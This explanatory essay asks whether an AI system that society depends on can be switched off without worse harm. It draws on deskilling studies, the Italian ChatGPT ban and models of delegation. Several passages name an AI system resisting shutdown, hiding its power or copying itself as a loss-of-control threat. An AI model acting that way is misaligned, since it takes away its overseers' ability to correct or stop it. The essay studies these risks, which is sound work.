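# Whether a deeply embedded AI system can be switched off without worse harm than keeping it

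## What does it mean to switch off an AI system that a society depends on?

An embedded AI system is one that people have built other services, workflows and skills around, so that these fail or degrade when it stops. Stopping it therefore causes damage separate from the problem that prompted the shutdown. A society can have the technical and legal power to shut such a system down and still be unable to do so without unacceptable harm.

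Suppose one model screens a country's card payments for fraud, drafts the notes that its hospital doctors sign, and schedules its freight. The developer then discovers that the model occasionally passes confidential records to outsiders, and nobody can predict when. The developer could disable it within the hour, and the government could order the developer to do so. But the banks have let go most of the analysts who once reviewed suspicious payments, the hospitals have booked more patients per doctor because doctors no longer type, and the haulage firms have stopped paying for their old dispatch software. If the developer disables the model tonight, banks must either let fraud through or turn away honest customers, hospital wards will fall behind, and lorries will sit in depots without schedules.

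The phrase "kill switch" conflates the technical means to stop the system, the legal authority to use those means, and the ability to cope with the consequences. The country in the example lacks only the last of these.

For some AI systems, the means and authority to switch them off clearly exist. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody. It announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), while disputing the government's reasons. As Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*, the government never stated the order's legal basis, but the order worked. The episode is weak evidence about whether anyone could bear losing a system they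 depended on. The models had been out for only three days, so hardly anyone can have rebuilt a business around either one. Anthropic's other models also stayed available, and access to the two was restored on 1 July.

Most legal and technical writing on shutdown deals with the means and authority to stop a system. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, kept 1,213 for analysis, and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of them. Where someone could have stopped the system and nobody did, either legal authority or technical capacity was missing. An owner who has both but does not dare to act has a different problem, which a better switch or a clearer statute would not solve.

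*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) separates whether an AI system is trustworthy from whether the service would survive losing it. A bank's model may be accurate, fair and well documented even though the bank has only one supplier, no substitute and no rehearsed way of carrying on without it. British rules require financial firms to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, meaning the most disruption they can accept, and to show that they can stay within it. This offers a rough way to measure how well a firm could bear a shutdown. It also suggests defining dependence as the loss a society or organisation would suffer if the system stopped, given the substitutes and skills available at that moment. By this definition, a firm that has dismissed its dispatchers depends far more on an AI freight scheduler than one that has kept them.

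### Three courses and two harms

The country with the unsafe model can keep the system running, shut it down immediately, or decommission it in stages. Immediate shutdown means stopping the system everywhere at once, without first building replacements. Staged decommissioning means withdrawing the system one function at a time, on a schedule, while putting replacements in place.

Each option must be judged by two harms. The harm of removal is the damage caused by stopping the system, including damage that lasts after the transition. The harm of keeping is the expected damage from the system while it runs. Keeping the system avoids the harm of removal for now but incurs the harm of keeping for as long as the system stays on. Immediate shutdown incurs the harm of removal but avoids the harm of keeping. Staged decommissioning incurs some of both, because the system keeps running while it is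 phased out.

The trade can be written in one line. Let *K* be the expected harm from running the system during a staged withdrawal, *R*₀ the harm of removal if it stops today, and *R*₁ the harm of removal if replacements go in first. Staged decommissioning does less harm than immediate shutdown when

*K* < *R*₀ − *R*₁,

that is, when the danger the country runs during the withdrawal is smaller than the damage the replacements prevent. Nothing guarantees that *R*₁ will be the smaller of the two removal harms. A schedule that produces no working replacements merely postpones *R*₀ and adds *K* to it.

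The two sides of the inequality are not equally easy to estimate. Declined payments and cancelled appointments are close to certain and easy to count. The harm of keeping the system may be a small chance of something enormous, about which experts disagree by orders of magnitude. Officials who must answer for next week's cancelled appointments have an obvious reason to prefer delay, so their preference is not evidence of which harm is larger. A system that works against its own shutdown raises *K*, because a long withdrawal gives it notice and time to resist.

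Engineers have dealt for decades with machines that are dangerous to stop suddenly. Perez gives the example of a chemical plant, where a running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. An operator who cuts the power may cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent. American workplace-safety law allows for this by letting the operator shut down "in a safe and orderly manner" even when a court halts an operation because of imminent danger. Software agents pose a similar problem because they leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent. In the freight example, thousands of half-completed bookings would remain after the scheduler was switched off. But the comparison makes the AI system look easier to shut down than it is, because the plant's designers worked out the order of shutdown before anyone started it up, and no one has written such a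 procedure for a model that strangers have built into three industries.

### Degrees of "off"

In practice, "off" has several degrees. The mildest is throttling, where the operator leaves the system running but gives it less to do or less power to do it. For example, a fraud screen might keep scoring payments while only a human clerk can block a card. In Perez's terms this is a soft stop, which takes away a system's permissions or tools, as opposed to a hard stop, which revokes its identity and authorisations altogether.

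An operator can also remove the system from some uses and leave it in others. The return of Fable 5 is a small real example. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that inspects requests, to catch the behaviour that had alarmed the government. Requests it blocks go to an older and less capable model, Opus 4.8. The classifier stops the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, so even this narrow removal disrupts some legitimate work, though modestly.

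Substitution goes further and replaces one AI system with another. In February 2026 President Trump told most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products at once, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase out those already embedded in military platforms, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. The order thus combined immediate shutdown with staged decommissioning. By September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration and early deployments of other frontier models tuned for military use. The withdrawal came more than a month after the deadline, according to Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026).

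Substitution ends a society's dependence on a particular supplier, but not on AI. An analyst who has stopped doing a task by hand does not have to relearn it when a new model replaces the old one. That makes substitution much easier than the last degree of "off", in which the AI is removed and people and ordinary software take the work back. Whether substitution is an option depends on the fault. If confidential records leak because of a mistake peculiar to one model, the banks can buy another, but if the cause is a training method that every developer uses, the replacement would have the same leak. The withdrawals of 2026 were substitutions, so they are little evidence of how a hospital would manage with no model at all.

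For any of these degrees, a fallback limits the harm. A fallback is a tested replacement, whether a weaker model, ordinary software or people, that takes over when the system stops. Written procedures that nobody has tried don't qualify, because nobody knows whether they will work.

Governments might also leave existing AI systems running and ban only the training of new models above a threshold of computing power, as described in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). This would avoid most of the harm of removal, because the fraud screens and freight schedulers would stay in service. It works only if no existing system is catastrophically dangerous. If one turned out to be, governments would also have to monitor or restrict its use, which would be far more burdensome.

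### From "hard to unplug" to "irreversible entanglement"

By 2023, AI safety researchers were discussing dependence as one of six properties that can make a system hard to unplug. A system may gain power faster than people can react (rapidity), or it may gain power or turn to harmful ends without people noticing (imperceptibility). It may have so many redundant parts that no single failure brings it down (robustness). It may protect itself with anything from weapons to lawyers and public relations (defence), or copy itself and spread (expansionism). Even a system with none of these five properties can be hard to unplug if enough valuable things depend on it. People who would lose their livelihood or comfort have a reason to oppose its removal, so the claim that "we can always unplug it" is unclear about who "we" includes.

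*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how competition makes a society dependent on AI. Firms that decline to let AI guide their decisions lose ground to firms that accept it. Once AI-managed operations set the pace, a firm needs still more AI to keep up, and the systems move from writing emails to running departments and supply chains. No one seizes control, and each step looks sensible at the time. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the next stage "irreversible entanglement". By then, essential infrastructure could collapse without AI, people have lost the skills to take over again, and switching the AI off would do more and more harm as time passes.

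*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method from safety engineering, describes one way people could lose control of an AI system, in which its human controllers see that it should go offline but will not take it offline. Their reasons may be economic (revenue), operational (services that would fail), political (investors who would object) or psychological (people who have staked their reputation on a project are slow to see its faults). *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) gives the most extreme version of the operational reason, that shutting down AI embedded in power grids, communications and finance might disrupt civilisation itself.

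The mechanism is plausible and the pressure from competitors is real, but the argument does not support the word "irreversible". Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI infrastructure to power grids, which no country can shut off without immense harm. That is true, but utilities routinely retire individual power stations once others can carry the load, and hospitals keep generators for outages. The comparison shows that stopping everything at once would be ruinous, but if anything it suggests that people could withdraw the parts in order.

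Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis published in October, accept the danger and reject the inevitability. An organisation, they write, may keep both legal authority and physical access and still find intervention harder and harder, because it has no workable alternative. But independent fallbacks, retained human expertise and tested transition procedures can all bring the cost of interruption down. What counts is whether people can reverse the delegation in practice; a nominal right to withdraw it settles nothing. They set out the capacity to intervene as a function of six things:

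*C* = *f*(*L*, *O*, *A*, *I*, *D*, *B*)

Here *L* is the ability to locate the dangerous process, *O* how far people can observe what it does, *A* effective authority to intervene, *I* the ability to isolate or interrupt the relevant parts, *D* the dependence of important functions on the system, and *B* independent fallback capacity. The paper doesn't specify the form of *f* or how to measure the terms, so the expression is useful only as a checklist. The first four terms concern finding the process and having the means and authority to stop it. A government could do perfectly on all four and still be unable to switch the system off without serious harm, because *D* is high and *B* is low. The fallback has to be independent because extra copies of the dangerous model would keep the freight moving but make the danger harder to remove, and a backup that shares the model's fault can't serve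 as a fallback.

The disagreement, then, is about whether anyone will pay for fallbacks and idle expertise while competitors do not. Hendrycks and colleagues give reasons to doubt it. Sienicki and Sienicki show what the money would buy, but not that anyone will spend it. Barnett's position is between the two. Of fifteen ways governments could lose the option of restraining AI, he rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including the release of catastrophically dangerous models, but he rates societal dependence as only difficult to reverse. These ratings are one researcher's judgements and are not based on measurements.

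### Why the end of central planning is relevant

Some measurements do exist for an older case, the end of central planning in Central and Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, which is the best-studied removal of an institution that coordinated whole societies. Until 1989, state offices there decided much of what factories made, where they got their materials and who received the product. Factories, careers and whole towns had grown up around the plan. Many people relied on it even though they thought it harmful, much as the hospitals in the example rely on the unsafe model. Over the next few years, more than twenty countries dismantled it at different speeds and in different orders, and economists have been studying the consequences ever since.

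Four terms from that work recur in comparisons with AI. Shock therapy is the rapid, simultaneous freeing of prices and trade, cutting of subsidies and privatisation in former command economies. It is the closest economic parallel to immediate shutdown. Gradualism, the parallel to staged decommissioning, is reform in steps, with the old institutions still running while new ones grow. Hysteresis is a lasting effect of a temporary cause, which means that restoring the old conditions does not restore the old state. For example, a dispatcher who leaves the trade during a bad year may not come back in a good one. Sequencing is the choice of what to reform or withdraw first, such as whether to remove an unsafe model from hospitals before removing it from banks.

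## How does dependence make shutdown more costly over time?

The harm of removing an AI system depends on when it is removed. If the country in the example had disabled its model a month after installing it, the banks would still have employed their analysts and the haulage firms would still have been paying for their old dispatch software. Five years later, switching off the same model, with the same fault, does far more harm (*R*₀ in the earlier inequality has risen) because firms have cut staff and rebuilt their software around it, and people have stopped practising the work.

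### Staff, software, suppliers and competitors

A firm that automates its dispatching still pays its dispatchers every month but sees the benefit only when the scheduler fails, so their jobs are an obvious thing to cut. Shu and Wei describe this incentive in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026), a theoretical paper without data. In their model, a competitive organisation tries to minimise the combined cost of human review, the AI's work and delay. That total leaves out the loss if the AI stops, so the organisation will cut its reviewers as far as its service obligations allow. Rules such as Britain's impact tolerances are an attempt to make organisations account for that loss.

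Firms can also cut the junior jobs in which people become experts. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) cites early studies that found junior hiring falling at firms that adopt AI. Firms save money immediately, but the effect on a shutdown may not appear for a decade, when senior staff retire and fewer people are trained to replace them.

Meanwhile the work itself takes the shape of one particular model. A hospital that has used the note-drafting model for two years has probably built its templates around the model's phrasing, bought billing software that expects its format, and taught its clerks where it tends to go wrong. Shu and Wei put this into a formula for how attractive a system is to its users:

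*U* = *q*/*c* + *ηm*

The choice between AI systems depends on their quality, their cost, how well each fits everything already built around the incumbent, and how much that fit counts. Past use improves the incumbent's fit, which attracts more use. Suppose the incumbent scores 1.0 on quality per unit of cost, and a rival with no fit at all scores 1.5. Once the incumbent's bonus for fit exceeds 0.5, a hospital that uses it has good reason to keep it, even though the rival is the better model. Dependence therefore makes even replacing a system harder. The Pentagon overran a six-month deadline when it was only exchanging one AI supplier for another.

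If the formula is right, work also concentrates in a few systems, and society's loss can then exceed anything its firms have planned for, even if each firm's plan is sound by itself. A haulier whose scheduler fails can hire temporary dispatchers or pass its loads to a competitor. But if every haulier uses the same model, an order to disable it would leave them all needing the same temporary staff on the same morning, with their competitors' lorries standing still too.

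Competition also makes shutdown more costly if, as Hendrycks and colleagues argue, firms that hold back from adopting AI lose ground. A haulier that keeps its dispatchers, for example, has people who plan routes by hand every day, which is about as well tested as a fallback can be. When that haulier goes bankrupt, the country loses some of its capacity to plan routes without AI.

These pressures are plausible because ordinary cost-cutting is enough to create them, but the case for them is mostly argument, and Shu and Wei do not estimate how strong they are in any real industry. Some of them also stop growing at some point, such as when a firm has dismissed all its dispatchers. Skill can keep declining for as long as people stay away from the work, and researchers have studied this decline in experiments.

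### Losing a skill and never learning it

A doctor who did a task well before the AI arrived and does it worse afterwards has lost a skill, while a trainee who used the AI from the first day and cannot do the job alone never learned one. Fan distinguishes the "stock" of existing expertise from the "formation" of new expertise. After a shutdown, the doctor may need only some practice, but the trainee needs full training and somebody to give it.

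The best-known evidence that professionals lose an existing skill comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined the records of 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI for spotting polyps in late 2021. Each doctor had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The clinics turned the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or cancer in 28.4 per cent of examinations (226 of 795). In the three months after, the rate in unaided examinations was 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

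If the AI caused that fall, a clinic that lost its AI would do worse than it did before it bought one. But this was an observational comparison of two periods, and other things changed between them besides the AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The clinics with the highest detection rates at the start also fell furthest, which can happen by chance alone. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove the effect. In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations even with the AI on, a lower rate than they had achieved on their own a few months earlier. Either the doctors' own detection had declined by more than the AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

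Other studies of doctors have not repeated the result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in this one study only. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. A commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring, but doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill.

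In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) ran a trial closer to an actual shutdown, because they took the AI away. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the AI. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, this share was effectively unchanged, at 28.3 per cent before the AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after it. For the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent with the AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent after it. The inexperienced doctors' before and after rates were not significantly different once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors.

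Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work got worse, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The loss may therefore be real but temporary, which would make a shutdown less harmful. But the Norwegian trial is a weak test of this. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI, so perhaps they never relied on it, and some of the inexperienced ones did very few examinations in the last phase.

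The evidence on failure to learn is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign learners to use AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment with nearly 1,000 secondary-school pupils practising mathematics in Turkey. Pupils with plain access to GPT-4 did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than pupils without it, but 17 per cent worse in a later unaided exam. Pupils whose version gave hints and withheld solutions did 127 per cent better in practice and showed no detectable deficit in the exam. The study compared pupils' exam scores with those of other pupils rather than with their own earlier scores, so it shows that pupils with plain access learnt less, not that they forgot anything.

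Adults at work show the same pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers complete two tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half the developers had an AI assistant. On a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, the assisted group scored 17 per cent lower, and on average it had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill people need when they take over from a faulty machine. Scores also seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four developers who handed it all the coding averaged 39 per cent on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 per cent. Those groups are tiny, and the developers chose how to use the assistant, so the higher scores may only show that keener learners chose to ask about concepts.

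*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a smaller effect in an experiment with logic puzzles that varied the price of AI help. People with cheap help asked for more of it and improved less than people with none, but the difference was only weakly significant. By contrast, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that a single study session raised unaided test scores by about one standard deviation, and that access to AI increased this gain by about a quarter. A smaller advantage remained a week later. The students with AI were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may account for some of their lead. Still, AI evidently doesn't have to stop people learning. The damage seems to come when it does the thinking for them, and a firm under pressure to save time will tend to use it that way.

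Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people who lost an AI assistant then solved fewer problems than people who had worked without one. This effect is neither forgetting nor failure to learn. In three online experiments with 1,222 people, they gave some participants an assistant for most of a session of about 15 minutes, then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, on fractions, the AI group solved 57 per cent of the final problems and the control group 74 per cent, but the rule for excluding participants may have exaggerated the gap. A larger repeat corrected this and found 71 per cent for the AI group and 77 per cent for the control group. In the reading comprehension experiment, the figures were 76 and 89 per cent. The AI group also skipped more problems, although in the larger fractions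 experiment that difference could have been due to chance.

In the study by Liu and colleagues, adults who had used AI for fraction problems did worse than a control group once it was taken away. The control group had had more practice that day, and some of the AI users seem to have stopped trying, though they could mostly do the problems and would not have forgotten fractions in fifteen minutes. The 61 per cent who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers scored 11 percentage points lower than they had before the session, while those who had asked for hints did not decline. The study tested people only immediately after the AI was removed, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts an hour or a month. The result suggests that the first day of a shutdown could go worse than the staff's real abilities would predict.

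Fan concludes that no finding so far supports a claim about a whole society in either direction, because the experiments that can identify a cause are small, and the large records of AI use do not include what people can do without it. One partial exception is the data from an online learning platform with 3.2 million recorded interactions. After ChatGPT's release, students there spent less time on the kinds of problem that AI can solve, and their results fell in supervised tests but rose in unsupervised ones.

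### A model in which human capability collapses

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to turn such findings into a forecast. Their model follows two quantities. *H* is human capability, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence, and *D* is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. The AI's own capability is *K*, which has nothing to do with the *K* that stood for harm in the earlier inequality. Capability changes according to

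d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*  (1)

The first part is learning, at a rate *α*. People learn only from the tasks they still do, hence the factor 1 − *D*. They learn faster when they already know something, hence *H* + *ε*, where *ε* is a small number (0.01) for what training can achieve with people who know nothing. Learning slows as they approach mastery, hence 1 − *H*. The second part is forgetting, at a rate *β*, which grows with delegation. Delegation follows its own equation:

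d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + *δD*(1 − *D*)*D̄*  (2)

People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and *γ* measures how sensitive they are to this. They also copy the people around them, whose average delegation is *D̄*, and *δ* measures how strongly they do so.

The two equations form a feedback loop in which delegation lowers capability, lower capability widens the AI's lead, and a wider lead encourages more delegation. This loop produces two stable states. In one, people keep full capability and delegate nothing (*H* = 1, *D* = 0), which is stable as long as *K* is below 1. In the other, people delegate everything and have no capability left (*H* = 0, *D* = 1), which is stable whatever the value of *K*. A tipping point separates the two states, and a society's starting point determines which one it moves toward.

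Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, with random variation, for values of *K* from 0.50 to 0.99. While *K* stayed below 0.80, average capability stayed above 0.80. At *K* = 0.85 it was 0.594, at 0.90 it was 0.162, and at 0.95 it was 0.045. Capability fell most steeply near *K* = 0.85, which they call the critical threshold. If something like this happened in reality, a modest upgrade to a model could multiply the harm from switching it off without anyone noticing until they tried.

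People who stop doing one thing may get better at another, but the new skill doesn't replace the lost one in a shutdown. A dispatcher who has become an excellent negotiator still can't plan that night's lorry routes. Even without a shutdown, the benefit is limited. Park and colleagues added a second skill and let people spend the freed time on it. Overall capability rose a little, but only while the AI was good at one skill and poor at the other.

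The threshold of 0.85 is less certain than its two decimal places suggest. In the equations alone, the capable state stays stable until *K* reaches 1, and the lower figure appears only in the simulation. Every simulated population starts with capability of about 0.8 and delegation of about 0.1, and because the system has two stable states, other starting values can lead to a different outcome. The simulation also depends on the breadth of tasks the AI can do, set at 0.7, which neither equation includes. Park and colleagues varied the other settings and found thresholds between roughly 0.82 and 0.92. They also scored real models by dividing their benchmark results by those of human experts. GPT-4 scored 0.86 in March 2023, which would mean the world passed the threshold years ago. They call it a hypothesis that follows from the model, not an established fact.

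The link to data is thin as well. To estimate forgetting, they took one observed decline from each of four fields and solved

*β* = −ln(1 − decline)/*t*

For colonoscopy, a relative decline of 21 per cent over 12 weeks gives *β* = 0.02 per week. But a curve with one adjustable number can always be fitted to one data point, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. The formula also leaves out learning, so these fits cannot test the threshold or the speed of recovery. The inputs are questionable too. For aviation, the model treats 38 per cent of pilots failing a test as a 38 per cent loss of capability. For education, it treats the 17 per cent gap that Bastani and colleagues found between two groups of pupils as forgetting, although the pupils had never learnt the mathematics in question.

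Park and colleagues also fitted equation (1) to 102 national mathematics scores from PISA, the international school tests, covering 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The fit is close (*R*² = 0.946), but they had no figures for delegation to AI and used internet adoption instead. For nearly all of that period, pupils had no chatbot to delegate to. Internet use rose in many different countries over those two decades, along with much else that might affect school results. Park and colleagues accept that the fit does not establish a cause.

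### Is the loss nearly irreversible?

The model's most alarming result is that lost capability recovers very slowly. Park and colleagues estimate that recovery takes about 1/(*αε*) time steps. With *ε* = 0.01 and the *α* of 0.05 used in their simulations, it would take about 2,000 time steps to get from zero to half of full capability, even after all the AI is gone. They conclude that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover.

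That does not follow from their own equation. If a government switches off the AI and nobody can delegate, then *D* = 0 and equation (1) becomes

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)

Integrating from *H* = 0 to *H* = ½ gives the time to recover half of full capability:

*t* = ln[(1 + 2*ε*)/*ε*] / [*α*(1 + *ε*)]

With *ε* = 0.01 this is ln(102)/(1.01*α*), or about 4.6/*α*. At *α* = 0.05 that means 92 time steps, not 2,000.

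In this model people learn faster the more they know, and the mistake is to treat the very slow starting pace as constant. When capability (*H*) is zero, people learn at a rate of only *αε*, but the rate has almost doubled by the time *H* reaches 0.01, and it keeps increasing. Elsewhere in the same paper, a test of different values of *ε* gives a recovery time of 77.8 steps for *ε* = 0.01, which is close to what the equation gives if capability starts at 0.01 instead of zero.

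With the simulations' forgetting rate of 0.03, complete delegation lowers capability from 1 to 0.01 in about 154 steps. Without AI, capability climbs back to 0.9 in about 121 steps. This contradicts Park and colleagues' statement that recovery is "orders of magnitude" slower than the loss.

The claim also fails for smaller values of *ε*. Making *ε* a hundred times smaller only doubles the recovery time, which depends on the logarithm of *ε*. Capability stays at zero permanently only if *ε* is exactly zero, meaning that nobody can teach the skill or work it out again.

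Ten years of delegation would not take centuries to reverse under any of the paper's three very different values for *α*, the speed at which people learn. In the four fields *α* is 1.0, so a doctor who had lost all capability would regain half of it in under five weeks. In the simulations it is 0.05 per step, and a step has no fixed length. In the fit to school scores it is 0.013. If the unit there is a year, recovery from zero to one half would take about 350 years. But the forgetting rate in the same fit is only 0.004 a year, so a decade of complete delegation would remove about 4 per cent of capability, which people would regain in roughly another decade.

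This corrects the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that real people would recover quickly. In the model, people can practise on every task from the first day, whereas a hospital cannot let untrained staff learn on its patients. Ninety-two steps could also be a very long time if each step is a month and the work is running a power grid. The post-communist economies offer better evidence than this model on whether the damage done in that time lasts.

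The trap in the model comes from equation (2). As long as the AI is available and better than people are, they keep delegating and their skills never recover. The trap results more from this choice than from memory, so a shutdown would end it by removing the choice. Everyone would then have to live with poor human performance while people relearn, and the longer they have delegated, the lower the skill level they start from.

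How far performance falls after a shutdown depends partly on who is left to do the work. A haulage firm that loses its scheduler after two years can call its former dispatchers, who will be out of practice but will remember the job. After twenty years most of them will have retired, and if the firm stopped hiring juniors, nobody will have learnt the work from them. A whole trade can be lost this way even if no one forgets how to do it. The learning trials lasted between a quarter of an hour and a few weeks, which is far too short to show how quickly that happens.

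## What has happened when AI systems were withdrawn?

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train it. The authority lifted the ban about four weeks later, after OpenAI had responded to its concerns. ChatGPT had been public for only four months, so Italians did not yet depend on it much, and few employers are likely to have dismissed staff or rebuilt software because of it. But because the ban was sudden and applied only in Italy, economists could compare Italians with people in nearby countries who had kept their access.

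Two teams did so with records from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together, and which logs each change with the time. Both used a method called difference-in-differences. If *Y* is some measure of output, the estimated effect of the ban is

(*Y* in Italy after − *Y* in Italy before) − (*Y* elsewhere after − *Y* elsewhere before)

The second bracket removes changes that affected programmers everywhere that month. The estimate is sound if Italian programmers would otherwise have followed the same trend as the others.

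Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain, comparing the Monday and Tuesday before the ban with those after it. Without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers were 2.4 percentage points (about 10 per cent) more likely to do any recorded work on a given day, and the quality of their work rose. Experienced programmers' output hardly changed. When the researchers extended the comparison to 11 April, the less experienced programmers' gain shrank, and experienced programmers closed fewer "issues" (reported bugs and requests), perhaps because they had mostly used ChatGPT for debugging.

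Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that the ChatGPT of early 2023 often produced code that did not work, and that beginners lost time trying to fix it. The two days also fell in the week before Easter, when many Spaniards take holidays. But a placebo test on GitHub activities that do not involve ChatGPT, such as making a project public, showed no sign that the time of year explained the result.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Beyond Code*. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it ended. Losing ChatGPT cut productivity, measured by new projects, code changes and proposed changes, by 6.4 per cent. The effect was largest among less experienced developers, the same group that had seemed to do better without it.

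Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the length of time each study covered. They argue that programmers design, write, test and revise software over weeks, so a few days of records miss most of the effect. This is plausible, since a beginner who loses ChatGPT on Monday can carry on with code that was already half finished. But the two studies also used different comparison countries and different measures of output, so time may not fully explain the difference. The longer study is more relevant to anyone planning a shutdown, and it implies that the first few days can look misleadingly good.

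The 6.4 per cent is an average over every open-source developer in the data, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If a quarter of the Italians were using it and the ban had no effect on the rest, the users' output would have fallen by about 26 per cent (6.4 ÷ 0.25). Evasion of the ban would also hide part of the loss. Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative evidence that Italians soon turned to virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be abroad. However, Bonabi and colleagues concluded that neither this nor switching to other models changed their own results much.

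During the ban, developers also took up new programming languages 8.4 per cent less often. Bonabi and colleagues count this as a loss of learning, which seems to conflict with the experiments in which AI made people learn less. The two findings may concern different things, because someone who writes in an unfamiliar language with ChatGPT's help may be unable to write in it alone, and GitHub's records do not show whether they can.

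### Heavy users without their models

By 2026 some people depended on language models far more than people in Italy had. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten heavy users in South Korea to stop using them for four consecutive working days. Six of the ten were students, and the others included a junior software developer and a private English teacher. Four normally used a model more than twenty times a day. The participants wrote a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use a model, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

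The participants all kept working, but their work got slower and in places worse. They had often underestimated how long tasks would take, and some worked overtime. Others accepted a lower standard. One graduate student, for example, decided that emails to a professor did not need perfect English. Several were reluctant to ask colleagues for help because they thought it would be a burden, though two who did ask found people more helpful than the models. The junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". But participants also understood their work better and felt that it was more their own.

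Much of the disruption was postponed work. "I've been putting things off," one participant said, and planned to start on them once the study was over. Postponing tasks was workable because the study lasted only four days. If the models were never coming back, people would have to do those tasks by hand or drop them, and a diary study this short can't show which they would do.

The study probably missed the people whom a shutdown would hit hardest. One undergraduate said she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. The participants had also volunteered, and they knew when the models would return. Their colleagues kept using AI throughout, so participants could ask someone with a working model for help, but several felt that they were falling behind everyone else. A general shutdown would remove both that help and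 that disadvantage.

Unlike the Koreans, some of the 71 undergraduates in a laboratory experiment at a university in the American Midwest lost their AI without warning. One group worked without AI, one had ChatGPT throughout, and one expected ChatGPT but then lost it to a staged technical fault. All of them did timed verbal, mathematical and writing tasks. In the preliminary results, the students who lost ChatGPT wrote less and took longer than those who had never expected to have it. People who lose an assistant may therefore do worse for a while than people who never had one, much as Liu and colleagues found with fractions.

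The researchers then let the students revise their answers using an "advanced AI model" that gave wrong answers. Those who had just lost ChatGPT were more likely than the others to replace their own answers with the wrong ones. Each group had about 24 students, so the finding needs repeating, but it bears directly on fallback systems. If a hospital replaces its note-drafting model overnight with a weaker one, it relies on doctors to catch the additional mistakes. Doctors may be least inclined to check in the first days, when the replacement is least familiar.

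### Outages

Technical failures surprise users in the same way, but on a much larger scale. Ookla, a company that measures internet services, analysed 471 days of American reports to Downdetector, a website where users report faults. It counted a "disruption day" whenever reports about a service exceeded ten times their daily median. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that four major AI services had a combined six disruption days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

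Part of that increase may come from the way Ookla counts. Almost nobody reported faults with Claude in early 2025, and reports grew as its use did. If Ookla's median covers the whole period, those early months lower it, so a fast-growing service will pass ten times the median on days that are only moderately bad. ChatGPT, which was already popular, seems to have become more reliable. Its typical number of daily reports fell from 2,157 in April 2025 to 1,166 in April 2026.

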